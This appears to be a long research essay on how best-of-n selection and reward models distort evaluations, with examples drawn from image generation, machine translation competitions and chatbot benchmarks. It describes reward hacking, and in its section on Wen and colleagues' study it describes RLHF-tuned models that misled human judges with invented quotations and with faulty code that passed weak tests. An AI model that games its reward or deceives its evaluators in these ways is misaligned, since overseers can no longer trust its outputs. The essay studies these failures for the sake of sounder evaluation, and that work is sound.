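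*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three other models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept a large lead over their untrained versions after reinforcement learning. The lead held up to 16 attempts, the most tested. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gap narrowed as attempts increased. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a reversal that would appear at 128, but the results show that a trained model doesn't always lose its advantage as soon as both models can choose from several attempts.

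A reversal at $n=64$ is a valid result, because users who get the best of 64 outputs are better off with the untuned policy. When every system gets the same selection, a comparison measures the effect of training at one value of $n$, and the effect can have the opposite sign at another.

### Equal tries at unequal cost

Giving both sides the same $n$ can still give them very different amounts of computing. Crowson and colleagues timed their method, VQGAN-CLIP, and two of its rivals on the same processor, an NVIDIA V100. VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per picture, minDALL-E took 16 and the public GLIDE model took 10. VQGAN-CLIP's single draw therefore used more than twice as much computing as five minDALL-E pictures and nearly four times as much as five GLIDE pictures. By this measure, the rivals were at a disadvantage even though they were allowed the best of five.

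Matching the computing per picture ignores training. Crowson and colleagues estimate that minDALL-E took 792 hours of V100 time to train and the public GLIDE model took 19,200, while VQGAN-CLIP needed no training beyond what others had already done on its two components. By their estimate, VQGAN-CLIP uses less computing overall than minDALL-E for anyone who makes fewer than about 15,800 pictures, and less than GLIDE up to about 384,000. The comparison could therefore come out differently for a hobbyist than for a company running a popular service.

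A comparison that matches total computing may still pair a quick answer with a slow one. A developer with enough processors can generate 64 candidates at once, so the user waits little longer than for one, but VQGAN-CLIP's 400 steps have to run one after another.

Even after the developer has settled on a measure of cost, the winner can depend on the budget. Suppose policy A's outputs are half a standard deviation better than policy B's on average, vary as much, and cost 16 times as much to generate. For both policies, the same scorer, whose scores have a correlation of 0.46 with quality, selects the output. If the budget covers one output from A or 16 from B, B's selected output is better on average, at 0.81 standard deviations above B's mean against 0.50 for A's. With 64 times that budget, A gets 64 tries and B gets 1,024, and A is slightly better, at 1.58 against 1.49. B's extra tries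 help most when the budget is small, because each further increase in $n$ adds less.

Nichol and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by reporting their comparison with and without reranking. GLIDE generated pictures faster than DALL-E and used no reranking, so DALL-E used more computation per picture in the reranked conditions, but raters still preferred GLIDE's pictures.

### A scorer that suits one side

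Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee that the shared scorer works equally well for both sides. A developer's reward model has usually been trained on comparisons of the developer's own outputs, so it may detect their typical faults but miss a rival's. For example, ImageReward's training images all came from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion images. If ImageReward did pick the images in the six-model study, it may have chosen better among Stable Diffusion's ten than among DALL-E 2's.

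A modest difference in accuracy can produce a false win. Suppose two policies are equally good and equally varied, but the scorer agrees with judges on 65% of pairs from the first and 60% of pairs from the second. With ten candidates each, the first policy wins 57% of the time. With 64 each, it wins 61% of the time, a higher rate than the tuned policy achieved in Xu and colleagues' test. So an equal filter can't create a win between identical policies, but it can between policies that are merely equal in quality.

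A scorer's general bias toward one system's style need not change which outputs best-of-n selects, because each candidate is compared only with others from the same system. If the scorer adds one point to every picture from Stable Diffusion, the same picture still wins in each batch. The bonus would matter if candidates from both systems competed in a single pool, or if the developer discarded everything below a fixed score.

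When the rival is the developer's own untuned policy, selecting both systems' outputs with the reward model may help the rival more. Tuning has already pushed the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, and some of those scores are too high. In Xu and colleagues' appendix experiment, images from the policy tuned against ImageReward averaged 0.61 on ImageReward's scale, and images that HPS had picked from the untuned policy averaged 0.63. Yet people preferred the tuned images to the baseline 58% of the time and the HPS picks 67% of the time. Inflating every tuned image's score equally wouldn't change which one is selected from a batch, but the result does suggest that the reward model is less reliable on outputs tuned against it. If it also ranks those outputs less accurately, selecting with it will help the untuned policy more.

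A developer could let each company filter with its own scorer instead of a shared one. That would be a sensible way to compare two finished products, but a company with a better scorer could win with a worse policy. A third-party scorer removes the obvious conflict of interest, but it may have been trained mostly on one company's images. The only way to know is to measure how often it agrees with human judges on each policy's outputs separately. This requires human votes on unfiltered pairs from both policies.

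## The view that a separate judge is safeguard enough

A simpler proposal is to control only the judging. The developer may select outputs with any scorer, as long as the verdict comes from people or from an automatic measure not used in tuning or selection. If the scorer overrates padded answers, the selected answers will be padded, but judges who dislike padding won't reward it.

The argument can be made exact. Let $T$ be an output's true quality and $J = T + e_J$ the judge's value for it, where the error $e_J$ averages zero over random outputs. Among the outputs that the scorer selects,

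$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid \text{selected}] = \mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{selected}] + \mathbb{E}[e_J \mid \text{selected}]$$

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the scorer's ranking, the last term is zero and the votes measure real improvement, no matter how much the scorer overestimated it.

Even a perfect judge can't tell whether an improvement came from training or from selection. In Xu and colleagues' best-of-64 experiment, human judges preferred ImageReward's picks to the baseline 73% of the time, although nobody had changed the policy. So a separate judge can at best protect against reward hacking, and a developer who wants to credit the training still has to account for the effect of selection. Whether a separate judge gives even that protection depends on the last term of the equation.

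### Selecting translations with one metric and scoring them with others

Machine translation is a good field for testing this because it has many automatic metrics. Some, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Others, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, much like reward models.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *metric interference*, which occurs when developers use the same or related metrics to both improve and evaluate a system. All four researchers work at Unbabel, the company that developed COMET and the translation model Tower, so they were partly checking their own tools.

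They had a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower write 20 candidate translations of each text and chose one by *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. This method uses the other candidates as stand-ins for the missing human reference. With a pool of candidates $C$ for source text $x$ and a metric $m$, it picks

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} m(x, y, y')$$

which is the candidate that the metric rates highest, on average, when each candidate in turn serves as the reference. Pombal and colleagues repeated the selection with four metrics and scored the results with nine. The baseline, greedy decoding, is the temperature-zero setting described earlier and involves no selection. These are some of the results for English to Chinese:

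| Selected by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting with COMET raises the COMET score by more than a point. With a gap that size between ordinary systems, people would prefer the better-scoring one more than 90% of the time. But the chrF score falls by 3.5 points and the BLEU score by more than 4. Selecting with either of the two neural metrics also slightly lowers the other's score.

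A developer who selected translations with COMET could therefore report a clear improvement using MetricX or a clear decline using chrF, even though neither metric was used for the selection. MetricX is probably closer to the truth. Earlier human evaluations found that this kind of selection with neural metrics does improve translations, and metrics like chrF, which count shared characters, are poor at recognising a good translation with different wording. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics may be biased against the selected translations. But MetricX was trained on similar data to COMET, so its score probably overstates the gain.

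The researchers measured the distortion by comparing scores on individual translations. They first compared the small Tower model with a 70-billion-parameter version, without selection for either, and COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. When they compared the small model with and without selection by COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and about a third of the texts had a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score with selection. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points.

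This distortion also affects related metrics. Selecting with BLEURT also made COMET scores too high for a given change in chrF, though less so than selecting with COMET did. The two metrics' scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. In English to German, selecting with COMET raised the BLEURT score from 71.87 to 72.86. A team that selected with COMET and tested with BLEURT would have taken that gain as independent confirmation.

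Language models acting as judges had the same problem. When the judge model Prometheus 2 was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Filtering training data did less damage than selecting outputs. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected with different metrics from a pool of 10 million. On each metric, the top-scoring model was usually one trained on data chosen with that metric or a close relative. But filtering improved scores on most metrics, and for English to Chinese even chrF usually rose.

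The researchers compared COMET scores with human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from a 2024 competition. They compared the large Tower model, which used COMET to select its translations, and GPT-4, which used no metric, with four other systems that they were sure had not used COMET. For a given difference in human ratings, the difference in COMET scores was larger for Tower than for GPT-4. This is the most direct evidence that COMET overrates the translations it selects, although other differences between Tower and GPT-4 might also affect their COMET scores.

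### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction called MintAdjust, which estimates the score COMET would have given a translation if nobody had used COMET to choose it.

1. Collect translations from a system that used no metric for selection.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a statistical model, here a random forest of 1,000 small decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
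4. Score the selected translations with the other metrics, and replace their COMET scores with the model's predictions.

The method needs no human ratings, but its users have to know which metric was used for the selection. The other metrics are also somewhat distorted, as the BLEURT results show, so the correction can remove only part of the error.

The researchers tested MintAdjust by checking how well each metric reproduced human rankings of Tower against other systems. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, is 1 when a metric matches people both on which system is better and on how certain the difference is. Across all rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Against only the strongest rivals, the figures were 0.685 and 0.678. The correction did better, reaching 0.866, when it learned from every other system in the competition and used only metrics that compare a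 translation with a human reference. But the researchers tried many combinations on the same data, so some of that gain may be luck.

The separate metrics did no better than COMET. Against the strongest rivals, MetricX scored 0.652 and xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, scored 0.648. Evaluating with a different neural metric from the one used for selection is common practice, but it would not have helped here.

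### What happened in the translation competitions

The 2024 data came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose competition ends with human evaluation. Tower, which used COMET to select its translations, ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in every pair. For example, they put GPT-4 first for English to Chinese.

The accuracy figures for individual language pairs show where people disagreed with the metrics. Since the metrics always ranked Tower first, a figure near 1 means people did too, and a figure near 0 means they preferred the rivals. In comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, MetricX's accuracy was 0.996 for English to Czech, 0.30 for English to Japanese and 0.21 for Japanese to Chinese. So people also preferred Tower for English to Czech, but mostly preferred its rivals for Japanese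 to Chinese. The policy and selection method were the same for both pairs, and only the human ratings showed the difference.

A year later, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) opened with a warning that its automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs, and said that human evaluation would replace it. The organisers had tried to limit the problem by averaging several kinds of metric, including ratings from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were meant to be harder to game. But some teams had used the same rating method as a reward model. Once a competition announces its judge, or uses a publicly available one, teams can train their systems or choose their outputs to score well with it.

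The English-to-Egyptian-Arabic results show how far the metrics can diverge. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. All three trained metrics rated Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations clearly higher. xCOMET, for example, gave them 0.388 and Gemini's 0.267. GPT-4.1 rated Gemini's higher, by 84.5 to 75.0, as did Command A by a smaller margin. Tuning or selecting on the trained metrics would produce this pattern, but the scores alone don't prove that this happened. GPT-4.1 may instead favour text by large chat models like itself.

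Human evaluation didn't fully solve the problem either, because the organisers couldn't afford it for every system. The competition had 36 teams, but human raters typically saw 18 systems per language pair, chosen by automatic score. The first eight places went to the highest-scoring small, open systems, and the rest to the highest-scoring systems that remained. For everyone else, the automatic ranking became the official result. Even though the human judges were independent, a team that raised its metric scores by selection could therefore take a place in the human evaluation from a team with better translations.

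Teams are still working on better scorers. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a method that has candidate translations compete in a round-robin vote, and reports that its results match human judgements much more closely than those of standard metric-based selection. Translations chosen this way should be better for users and should also show a larger selection gain when people judge them.

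### How much two reward models have in common

The metrics in these studies differ in design and training data, so it is hard to tell what makes two of them err together. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They first trained the language model T5 from scratch five times, a stage called *pretraining*, using a different seed each time. The seed set the model's starting weights and the sample of text it read. They then turned each of the five models into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed and using the same human preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

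The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with people on 71.4% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. The researchers then had each model pick the best of $n$ outputs and had the others score its picks.

| Task | Single output | Best of $n$, scored by the model that picked it | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
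|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, $n=64$ | 0.673 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |
| Helpful replies, $n=32$ | 0.588 | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 |

The third column shows what a developer would report if the scorer judged its own picks. The judges in the fourth column share the scorer's pretrained model and differ only in the last stage of training, while those in the fifth differ in both pretraining and the last stage. For Reddit summaries, selection raised the scorer's own rating by 2.21 points. The gain was 89% as large when measured by judges with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by judges with different pretraining.

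The 76% holds even with two candidates and barely changes with $n$. This fits the earlier normal model, in which the second judge's share of the gain equals the correlation between the two models' scores, if those scores vary equally. So changing the judge removes a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, while the exaggeration grows with $n$, from 0.15 points at $n=2$ to 0.53 at $n=64$.

The fifth column still differs from the true gain because all 25 models learned from the same human votes, and any habit they picked up from those voters affects every column. A new random seed removes only the mistakes that come from chance in training. WebGPT's developers used a separate reward model, trained on different votes, to choose the number of answers. That would have removed some of the shared error, but both reward models presumably started from the same GPT-3, so the scores were probably still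 too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared mistakes when they tuned policies against the reward models with reinforcement learning. In the preference data, about 8% of helpful replies were formatted as lists. After tuning, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models, and with the average of all five. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models scored these changes as improvements, so a panel of them would not have caught the mistakes.

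The researchers evaluated the tuned policies with two models, a larger T5 trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. With heavy tuning, PaLM 2's ratings showed more reward hacking than the T5's did. A judge's training data therefore seem to matter more than whether it is formally a different model.

### Filtered entries on AlpacaEval

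AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Several developers entered small models whose answers a reward model had selected. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) lists win rates against the baseline for both versions of the benchmark.

| System | Selection | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLM 13B | best of 16 | 92.30% | 13.85% |
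| Tulu 2 13B | best of 16 | 91.06% | 13.83% |
| Tulu 2 13B | none | 88.12% | 10.12% |
| WizardLM 13B | best of 32 | 92.48% | 15.90% |
| WizardLM 13B | none | 89.17% | 12.03% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | none | 92.66% | 13.87% |
| Claude | none | 88.39% | 16.99% |

All three filtered systems beat Claude on version 1 and lost to it on version 2. Between versions, the benchmark's maintainers changed the baseline from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that almost every entry beat, to GPT-4 Turbo, which almost none did. They also replaced the judge, GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo, and began scoring by the judge's confidence in each choice instead of counting wins and losses. Because all of this changed at once, the reversal doesn't by itself show that the first judge had the same weaknesses as the reward models and the second didn't.

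The unfiltered systems' results don't support that reading. WizardLM and Llama 2 Chat, whose answers weren't selected, also beat Claude on version 1 and lost to it on version 2. The benefit of selection hardly changed. On the Bradley–Terry scale, Tulu's and WizardLM's results imply that the selected answers would beat the same model's unselected answers 58% to 60% of the time on both versions. The reversal comes from Claude doing better under the new rules.

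Using a separate judge doesn't make that judge independent of the reward model. UltraRM, the reward model released alongside UltraLM, was trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. When it selects answers for GPT-4 to judge, it is predicting GPT-4's votes from GPT-4's earlier ones. But Ye and Ng trained WizardLM's scorer without any GPT-4 ratings, and it still produced a similar gain. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than copying the judge, whether that is real quality or a preference that many language models share.

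Whitaker (2024) showed that such gains are easy to get. Using a publicly available reward model to pick the best of 10 answers raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on version 2 from 20.5% to 29.0%, above an older GPT-4's 23.6%. The answers also became about 6% longer. Whitaker warns against treating scores from leaderboards judged by language models as a measure of true performance.

### When people share the scorer's weaknesses

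Human judges can share a reward model's errors, because the model is trained to predict what people will vote for, including their mistakes. If the developer hires the contractors who labeled the training data for the final test and gives them the same guidelines, the judges will tend to err where the reward model does. For instance, if labelers are instructed to reward detail, the reward model learns to pick long answers, and the same instruction leads the judges to prefer them.

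Using new judges with new instructions, as WebGPT's developers did for their Reddit test, removes errors peculiar to one group but not errors that most people make. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite studies in which people approved of flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such a bias can pass from preference data into a reward model and then into the tuned system's behaviour.

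A small bias in the judges can produce a large win. In the normal model, suppose that 21% of the variation in judges' values comes from how confident an answer sounds, that the rest comes from its quality, and that the two are unrelated. A scorer that measured only confidence would agree with the judges on 65% of pairs, the same rate as ImageReward. Its best-of-64 picks would beat unselected answers 79% of the time, even though their quality would be no better. Hiring more judges would make the result more precise but wouldn't remove the bias, because all the judges share it.

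Nobody suggests that real scorers are this bad. But neither a human preference test nor the scorer's rate of agreement with people can distinguish this scorer from one that finds better answers equally often. That requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judges' impressions.

### Training that made people worse judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a language model answered a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, and the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether it worked. The researchers tuned each model with reinforcement learning and then had people judge whether outputs from before and after tuning were correct.

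For the stories, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, they hired 10 students who knew Python. The students had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which model had produced them and earned more for correct judgements.

The story task used two reward models. One was trained on people's assessments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where different people did a different task. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

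| Task and reward | Rise in share judged correct | Judges' error rate, before and after tuning | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The readers were no less careful, since they used the full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The tuned model invented more convincing quotations and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass all the tests the students wrote.

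This experiment tested tuning, not best-of-n selection, but it bears directly on the separate-judge view. The judges were fooled even though they were people who had played no part in choosing the outputs and, in the Chatbot Arena case, had little connection with the reward model's labelers. The programming reward matched the students' judgements (a correlation of 0.59) about as well as the students matched each other (0.63), while actual correctness correlated with their judgements at only 0.49. A developer would normally take such figures as a sign of a good reward model.

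### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward models in the story task were never given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable by GPT-4o's assessment. When the critics reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

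The researchers then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read whole stories. They also gave the reward model the story and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, whereas it had slipped from about 52% to about 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, Llama learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the missing text can't be the only cause of the original result.

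The critics didn't repeat the human study and retrained only one of the three setups. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and co-authors replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because human supervisors often can't read everything. But the original paper doesn't mention the restrictions and describes its setup as ordinary practice.

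I think the criticism largely defeats the claim that standard training makes models misleading, at least for the story task. But people still judged real outputs, and their judgements show what can happen when a developer optimises against a scorer that can't check the facts and then relies on people who have little time to check them. The readers had the whole story, which the reward model lacked, but they had three minutes and a story of that length takes about fifteen to read.

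The programming results are harder to dismiss, although the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The students typically wrote three to five tests for each program, and faulty programs passed them all. The benchmark's longer test list caught the faults because it checked cases that neither the reward nor the students had covered.

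## Whether selection hides reward hacking or amplifies it

The students missed faults in programs they were looking at. Selection adds a different problem, because it determines which faults reach the judges. Depending on the scorer's errors, selection can remove almost every failure before the test begins, or it can put a failure that the policy rarely produces in front of judges on half of the prompts.

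### Two calculations

Suppose a policy fails on 30% of its draws, and the scorer ranks every failed output below every sound one. With best-of-10, a judge sees a failure only if all ten candidates fail. The chance of that is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six prompts in a million. The reverse is the earlier case of a scorer that put the worst 1% of a policy's outputs first. One failure among 64 candidates is then enough to reach the judge, and the chance of that is

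$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

Both results come from one formula. As before, let $u$ be the share of the policy's outputs that score below a given output, and let $\varphi(u)$ be the failure rate among outputs of rank $u$. Best-of-n picks rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$P(\text{judge sees a failure}) = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the density concentrates near $u = 1$. With enough candidates, only the failure rate among the very highest-scoring outputs matters, however accurate the scorer is on the rest.

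The same scorer can therefore hide failures at one $n$ and amplify them at another. Suppose again that 30% of the draws fail. The scorer ranks failures that make up 29.5% of all draws at the very bottom, and the other 0.5% at the very top.

| Candidates, $n$ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the judge sees a failure | 30% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 27% | 72% |

A developer who tested this filter with four candidates would conclude that it worked very well, but with 256 candidates it would do more than twice as badly as no filter.

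These calculations assume that the candidates for a prompt are independent draws and that the policy fails equally often on every prompt. The first assumption holds if the policy generates each candidate separately. The second is usually false, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the policy fails on 55% of draws for half of the prompts and on 5% for the rest. Its average failure rate is still 30%, but with best-of-10, judges now see about 1,270 failures per million prompts instead of six. If the policy always fails on 30% of the prompts and never on the others, judges see failures on the full 30%, because every candidate for those prompts is a failure.

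Uneven failure rates weaken amplification too. If the 1% failure comes entirely from a tenth of the prompts, where it happens on 10% of draws, it appears in best-of-64 outputs for 10% of all prompts instead of 47%. So with the average failure rates held fixed, six per million is the lowest failure rate that best-of-10 can produce, and 47% is the highest that best-of-64 can produce.

With any scorer, best-of-$n$ can amplify the probability of an output by at most a factor of $n$. Sriraman and Block use this bound in their proofs. A fault that appears in one draw in a million will therefore still be rare after best-of-64.

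### Which failures count as reward hacking

If a developer trains a policy against a reward model and then uses the same reward model to select outputs, selection will tend to keep the hacked outputs, because they score highly. Most of the failures it removes will be of other kinds.

Selection can still hide some of the damage. If the developer has updated the reward model since training, the new version may give low scores to outputs that the old one overrated, and selection will then discard them. Heavy optimisation may also have harmed the policy in ways that the reward model scores badly, such as occasional gibberish, and selection will discard those outputs too. If the policy hacks the reward on every draw, selection neither hides nor amplifies the fault, because every candidate has it.

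Selection can also produce habits that look like the result of tuning, such as the surge in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Suppose an untuned policy writes a list 8% of the time and the scorer always ranks a list first. Best-of-8 would then show judges a list on 49% of prompts. No real scorer is that consistent, so reaching that share would take more than eight candidates, but judges would see the same habit whether it came from selection or tuning.

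### What a working filter conceals

Even if the scorer recognises every failure, judges who see only the outputs it selects learn little about how often the policy fails. Suppose they look at 1,000 best-of-10 outputs and find no failures. The failure rate of the *filtered* outputs is then below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. With such a scorer, if the policy fails equally often on each prompt, its own failure rate could be as high as 56%, because $0.56^{10}$ is about 0.003. With 64 candidates per prompt, it could be 91%.

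Rare but serious failures disappear even sooner. If a policy gives a dangerous answer on one draw in 1,000, a test with 10,000 unselected outputs should include about ten. If a good scorer instead picks each output from just two candidates, the expected number falls to 0.01. This protects users who get the filter, but anyone who runs the policy without it still faces the original risk, which the test did not reveal.

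Judges who see one output per prompt also can't tell whether the discarded candidates were nearly identical to it. Some image models lose so much variety in training that different starting noise leads to the same high-scoring picture. That picture may look excellent, and users will notice the repetition only if they ask for more than one. The lost variety can also reverse a ranking when the same selection procedure is applied to every system.

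A filter can also change who appears in the pictures. Suppose that half of a policy's pictures of doctors show women and half show men, and that both sets are equally good. The scorer rates the pictures of men half a standard deviation higher on average. The share of pictures showing men then rises from 50% with single draws to 63% with best-of-4 and 77% with best-of-64. A judge comparing two pictures at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

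Some widely used scorers have preferences of this kind. In April 2026, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues published *Bias at the End of the Score*, an audit of image reward models that included ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. They scored sets of pictures that differed only in the race or gender of the person shown. Every reward model consistently favoured some groups, and HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest. For pictures of people at work, the scores also tracked the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. A scorer like that would rank a picture of a typical-looking nurse or engineer above an equally good picture of a less typical one.

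The audit's more striking numbers come from a different procedure, in which Abdel Magid and colleagues left an image generator's weights alone and repeatedly adjusted the random noise it starts from to raise the reward model's score. The prompts for one test, such as a photo of a doctor working at a hospital, didn't mention race or gender. After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people appeared to show White people. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women turned into pictures of men. In another test, where the prompts did specify race and gender, optimisation with PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

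Best-of-n would produce smaller shifts, because it only chooses among pictures the generator has already made. But it uses the same scores, so the shifts should be in the same direction. To detect them, a researcher would have to count who appears across many filtered pictures and compare the result with unfiltered ones, which a preference test doesn't do.

### Worse outputs from more candidates

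Amplification is easier to document, since researchers only have to raise $n$ and measure quality. Stiennon and colleagues did this with up to 2,048 summaries per post, all written by the 1.3-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. They selected summaries with three of their reward models and with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. People's preference for the selected summaries peaked at a lower level and a smaller $n$ with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. Quality then appeared to fall much faster with ROUGE.

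ROUGE was a poor scorer from the start, agreeing with people on about 57% of pairs. Its agreement dropped to about 50% on summaries from a policy tuned with human feedback, so using it to select among these summaries would have been no better than choosing at random. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters also agreed with people less often on the tuned policy's summaries (62%, down from 70% before tuning). Part of the reason may be that these summaries were harder to tell apart, since people also agreed with each other less often about them (60%, down from 71%).

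The reward models made errors, and the larger one did better on one test but worse on another. The researchers took summaries of Reddit posts that told embarrassing stories rather than asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the spoiled version higher about two-thirds of the time, while the larger one, with 6.7 billion, did so only a quarter of the time. But when comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%. If a policy sometimes repeated itself, the larger model would be more likely to select the repetitive outputs for the judges to compare.

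The same team also found that, with an early version of the reward model, light reinforcement learning improved the summaries but heavy reinforcement learning made them worse, until people tended to dislike what the reward model scored highly. Selection can't move a policy nearly as far from the original. Best-of-2048 has a KL divergence of at most 6.6 from the original policy, while one of the heavily tuned policies had reached 250. Best-of-n would need about $10^{109}$ candidates to reach that divergence. At any given average score, however, people judged selected and tuned summaries about equally good, even though tuning had moved the policy further to reach that score.

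Tracing how quality changes over a wide range of $n$ takes many human votes. In their study of overoptimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained weaker "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, then compared the proxy and gold scores of selected outputs. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell. This design gives clean curves, but it can't detect faults that the gold model also misses.

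The evidence for images is thinner. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make 16, 64 and 256 pictures per prompt and used several scorers to pick the top one. The pictures chosen by BLIP-2, a general model for matching images and text, got worse as the number of pictures increased. At the larger numbers, some of CLIP's choices looked less realistic, and some of ImageReward's showed objects that were only partly in view. The paper shows these problems in example pictures but doesn't measure the decline. It also gives a likely cause, which is that BLIP-2 was hardly better than guessing at separating correct pictures from incorrect ones when prompts asked for a certain number of objects. BLIP-2 scored 0.565 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, compared with 0.657 for ImageReward and 0.731 for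 PickScore.

Problems with known answers can be scored without judges. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and used a public reward model to pick one answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model tended to favour long answers with many steps, whether or not they were right. One answer ranked near the top was wrong and also ignored the required format. The reward model had only ordinary answers to choose from when there were a few candidates, but could nearly always find a long and impressive one among hundreds.

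### The hacking threshold

The rise and fall has a simple mathematical explanation. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs with rank $u$ in the scorer's ordering. The average quality of the output that best-of-n selects is

$$A(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

This is the failure formula from above with quality in place of failure. If quality rises along the ranking and then falls near the top, $A(n)$ has at most one peak. Khalaf and colleagues call the $n$ at the peak the *hacking threshold*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for it:

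$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

For the mixed scorer in the table, which hid most failures but put a few on top, the threshold is five candidates.

What happens at large $n$ depends on the top of the ranking. The selected output's rank is on average $1/(n+1)$ below the maximum, so for large $n$

$$A(n) \approx q(1) - \frac{q'(1)}{n+1}$$

where $q'(1)$ is the slope of the quality curve at its top end. If quality is still rising there, more candidates help. If it is falling, $A(n)$ sinks towards $q(1)$. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call *reward grokking*), and decline from the start.

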